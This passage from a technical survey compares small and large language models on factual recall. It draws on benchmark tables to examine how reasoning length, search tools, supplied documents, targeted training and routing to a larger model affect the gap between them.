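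Longer reasoning can make up for smaller size on some tasks. At high effort, the smaller model beats the larger one at low effort on AIME 2025 (91.7% to 50.4%) and SWE-bench (60.7% to 47.9%), and about ties it on MMLU (85.3% to 85.9%). It still loses on the full HealthBench, 42.5 to 53.0.

This substitution requires the smaller model to write more tokens. The larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so the smaller one no longer saves computation once it writes about 1.4 times as many tokens. It still takes up only about a fifth of the memory.

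### Search and running code

OpenAI repeated some of the tests with tools, which for gpt-oss include a web browser and a way to run code. The gaps between the two models changed as follows.

| Test | Effort | Gap without tools | Gap with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Low | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| | High | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Low | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| | High | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Low | 10.3 | 10.1 |
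| | High | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Low | 229 | 402 |
| | High | 233 | 106 |

At high effort, tools help the smaller model more than the larger one on all four tests. At low effort, they widen the gap between the models on three of the tests, and the smaller model's Codeforces rating falls from 1366 to 1251. To use a tool, a model has to decide what to look up or run, read the result and work out what to do next. Each step depends on the one before, and a small model that reasons only briefly seems to handle this badly.

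The gap on Humanity's Last Exam narrowed from 4.0 points to 1.7, but this could be partly chance. The exam has about 2,500 questions, so the change is less than two standard errors. OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of looking things up from that of running code.

Search alone did less to narrow the gap between two Gemma 4 models. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, it raised the 31B's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 19.5% to 26.5% and the 26B-A4B's from 8.7% to 17.2%, narrowing the gap from 10.8 points to 9.3.

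A little algebra shows why. Suppose a remedy lets a model answer a share *s* of the questions it used to miss. If *s* is the same for both models, then

new gap = old gap × (1 − *s*)

Search corrected 8.7% of the 31B's misses and 9.3% of the 26B-A4B's, so it could hardly shrink the gap in points between them by much more than a tenth. The gap in log-odds fell further, from 0.93 to 0.55, because a similar gain in points raises the log-odds more for a model that started lower.

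The small change in points also fits the results of Li's memory probes. The two models score almost the same on them, so a shortage of stored facts is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The gpt-oss models differ much more in what they can recall, and tools at high effort corrected 7.2% of the smaller model's misses and 4.8% of the larger one's. The storage explanation predicts this pattern, but two pairs of models with different tools aren't enough to confirm it.

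### Can a model reason its way to a fact?

Longer reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never stored. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this into a bound. If a question has *m* equally likely answers, and the model's parameters hold *I* bits of information about the right one, then

chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

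A model that has no relevant information about a founding year with 500 candidates will be wrong at least 89% of the time, however long it reasons. With 4 bits of information about the year, it will be wrong at least 44% of the time. Reasoning could still help a model that has stored a fact but has trouble retrieving it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often that happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it without reasoning when given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They then asked about the fact directly, in both directions and in different wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't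 recall directly. Larger models differed mainly in storing more facts, so a small model has fewer for reasoning to recover.

The next table compares recall with reasoning off and on. The SimpleQA results come from Zhao and colleagues, and the TriviaQA results come from *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026).

| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
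|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 20.1% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA | 15.0% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | SimpleQA | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | SimpleQA | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss 20b | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8% | 12.7% |

On SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, reasoning widens the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini from 5 points to 19 and does not help the two small Qwen models. The GPT-5 comparison is rough because only the larger model was instructed to answer only when sure. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, reasoning helps a 7-billion-parameter model almost as much as a 20-billion-parameter one. Small models would show this pattern if they had stored the common facts but not the rare ones.

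The 1.5-billion-parameter model's result is harder to interpret. It scored about 65% on the MATH competition problems whether reasoning was on or off, so it may have kept working through problems in its visible answer when Ma and Hewitt switched reasoning off.

#### More reasoning, more wrong answers

Once a model is reasoning, making it reason for longer rarely improves recall. Zhao and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of 14 models and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. For gpt-oss 20b on SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points between low and high reasoning effort. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it tended to guess early and then invent supporting details.

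Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that weaker models gain more from reasoning, which seems to contradict the Qwen results. They used a different measure, though, counting whether any of up to 100 answers per question was right and reporting relative gains, which can be large when the starting score is low. Their weakest model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, was also much larger than the small models discussed here.

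Reasoning evidently helps recall partly through the extra computation, even when the added text has no content. When the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, though the benefit faded beyond about 2,000 tokens. Listing related facts helped more. To recall the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model first listed the other nine.

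When a model reasons by recalling related facts, errors in those facts can lead to a wrong answer. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, 41.4% of final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions explain some of that difference, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question. Small models recall fewer facts correctly, so recalling related facts should be less reliable for them, although Gekhman and colleagues didn't test that.

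Longer reasoning is more useful when the model has new information to reason about. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini hard research questions and a search tool, longer reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged.

### Giving small models the text

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions they had to answer from memory, questions they could research with a search engine, and requests about a supplied document. The table shows percentages correct for two pairs of models from the same developer, with the gap in log-odds.

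| Source of facts | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gap | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 55.8 | 16.0 | 1.89 | 63.2 | 30.7 | 1.35 |
| Search | 77.7 | 67.9 | 0.50 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 0.17 |
| Supplied document | 69.6 | 58.3 | 0.49 | 74.2 | 69.9 | 0.21 |

In both pairs, the gap is several times as large when models answer from memory as when they use a search or a document. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the memory questions, which inflates its gap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash declined only 5%. The three parts use different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of search or documents, and neither developer publishes its models' sizes. The gap may disappear on easier lookups. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the cleaned-up test that Gekhman and colleagues used, reports nearly perfect scores when models have tools.

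Even so, search doesn't always favour the smaller model. On FActScore, which checks the facts in short biographies, OpenAI measured error rates without browsing of 3.7% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 7.8% for nano, the smallest version. With browsing, the rates fell to 1.0% and 2.1%. Browsing removed about 73% of each model's errors, so nano still made about twice as many.

#### How small is too small?

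A model needs some reading ability before a passage helps it. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested models of three sizes, all trained on the same public collection of web text. They asked the models questions whose answers appear in that text, first without a passage and then with about 200 words surrounding the answer.

| Parameters | Question alone | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 1% | 2% |
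| 1.9 billion | 22% | 48% |
| 2.2 billion | 28% | 53% |

The passage roughly doubled the scores of the two larger models but barely changed the smallest model's score. Even with the passage, models did better on questions whose answers had appeared more often in training, so stored knowledge still mattered. Adding unrelated passages lowered their scores.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports much worse results for models of up to 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits. When given a passage containing the answer, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone, and it answered 42% of the questions it could answer alone incorrectly. Its overall accuracy still rose by 4 points, because there were far more questions it couldn't answer alone than questions it could.

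Those figures probably depend as much on the passages as on the model. Pandey searched 2% of Wikipedia for each answer and found a match for 76% of the questions. A sample that small is unlikely to answer that many questions, so many of the matching passages probably just mentioned the right name or date in another context. Gu and colleagues used a language model to filter out such coincidental matches. In Pandey's study, 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures were refusals to answer, which may sometimes have been the right response. The scoring also required an exact match, and a looser rule raises the 14.6% to about 21%.

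Irrelevant text seems to be a particular problem for small models. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models could approach larger systems when answering from scholarly papers, but that long, noisy context hurt them disproportionately. Having a small model do its own searching can add to the noise. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026), small models did better with explanations of the code prepared in advance than when they had to inspect the files themselves. These findings fit the low-effort results for gpt-oss, where the smaller model often gained less from tools. Jin and colleagues found that pruned models could still use a supplied passage long after their recall had declined, but those models did not have to find the passage themselves.

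### Training for one kind of task

Ma and Hewitt also tried to improve recall by training gpt-oss 20b on TriviaQA, rewarding it whenever its final answer was right. The table shows the effect on four tests, with GPT-5.2's scores where they measured them.

| Test | Before | After | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% | 90.8% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% | 57.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% | – |
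| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% | – |

The training closed about a third of the gap to GPT-5.2 on the test it targeted and a sixth on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, which tests rare facts, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The test questions weren't in the training set, so the model must mostly have become better at recalling facts it had already stored.

Its reasoning grew only from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and its score on MATH went up slightly. Other kinds of training have had worse side effects. Gemma 2 27B became worse at chained word problems when Hosseini and colleagues trained it for too long on single ones, and Gudibande and colleagues' models lost factual accuracy after training on ChatGPT's general conversations. Fine-tuning can also help models use retrieved text. In *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, it made small models better at ignoring partly irrelevant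 passages.

### Sending hard questions to a larger model

A routing system can let a small model handle most questions and pass the rest to a larger one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, ChatGPT's router chooses a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and how often answers are correct.

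The more often the small model fails, the less routing can save. A perfect router would send the larger gpt-oss model only the questions that the smaller one gets wrong, which are 15% of the questions on MMLU and 89% on Humanity's Last Exam. The pair would score at least as well as the larger model alone on both tests.

A real router has to predict which answers are wrong. One sign is that the small model declines to answer. On Cheng and colleagues' memory questions, GPT-5 mini answered 16% correctly and declined 68%. If GPT-5 took over the declined questions and did as well on them as on the whole set, the pair would score about 54%, close to GPT-5's 56% alone. This estimate is optimistic, because the declined questions are probably harder than average.

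The method fails with a model that rarely declines to answer, such as gpt-oss 20b in OpenAI's SimpleQA tests. Zhao and colleagues got it to decline more often by telling it to answer only when sure, but at high reasoning effort it went back to guessing. For factual questions, a router would therefore get a more useful signal from this model at low effort.

Disagreement between repeated answers is another sign that a model doesn't know the answer. When Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote over 15 answers instead of using one, the share of questions answered wrongly fell by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Most of the wrong answers became abstentions and few became right answers, so the vote was better at detecting when a model didn't know the answer than at finding the right one. But 15 answers take about 15 times as many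 tokens, which could easily cost more than asking the larger model.

The top margin takes less compute than a vote because the model calculates it anyway. Dutta and colleagues found that it was much narrower for Llama 2's wrong answers than for its right ones. Neither a vote nor a margin will catch an error that the model makes confidently every time, as GPT-4 did on one version of the riddle about Alice's brother.
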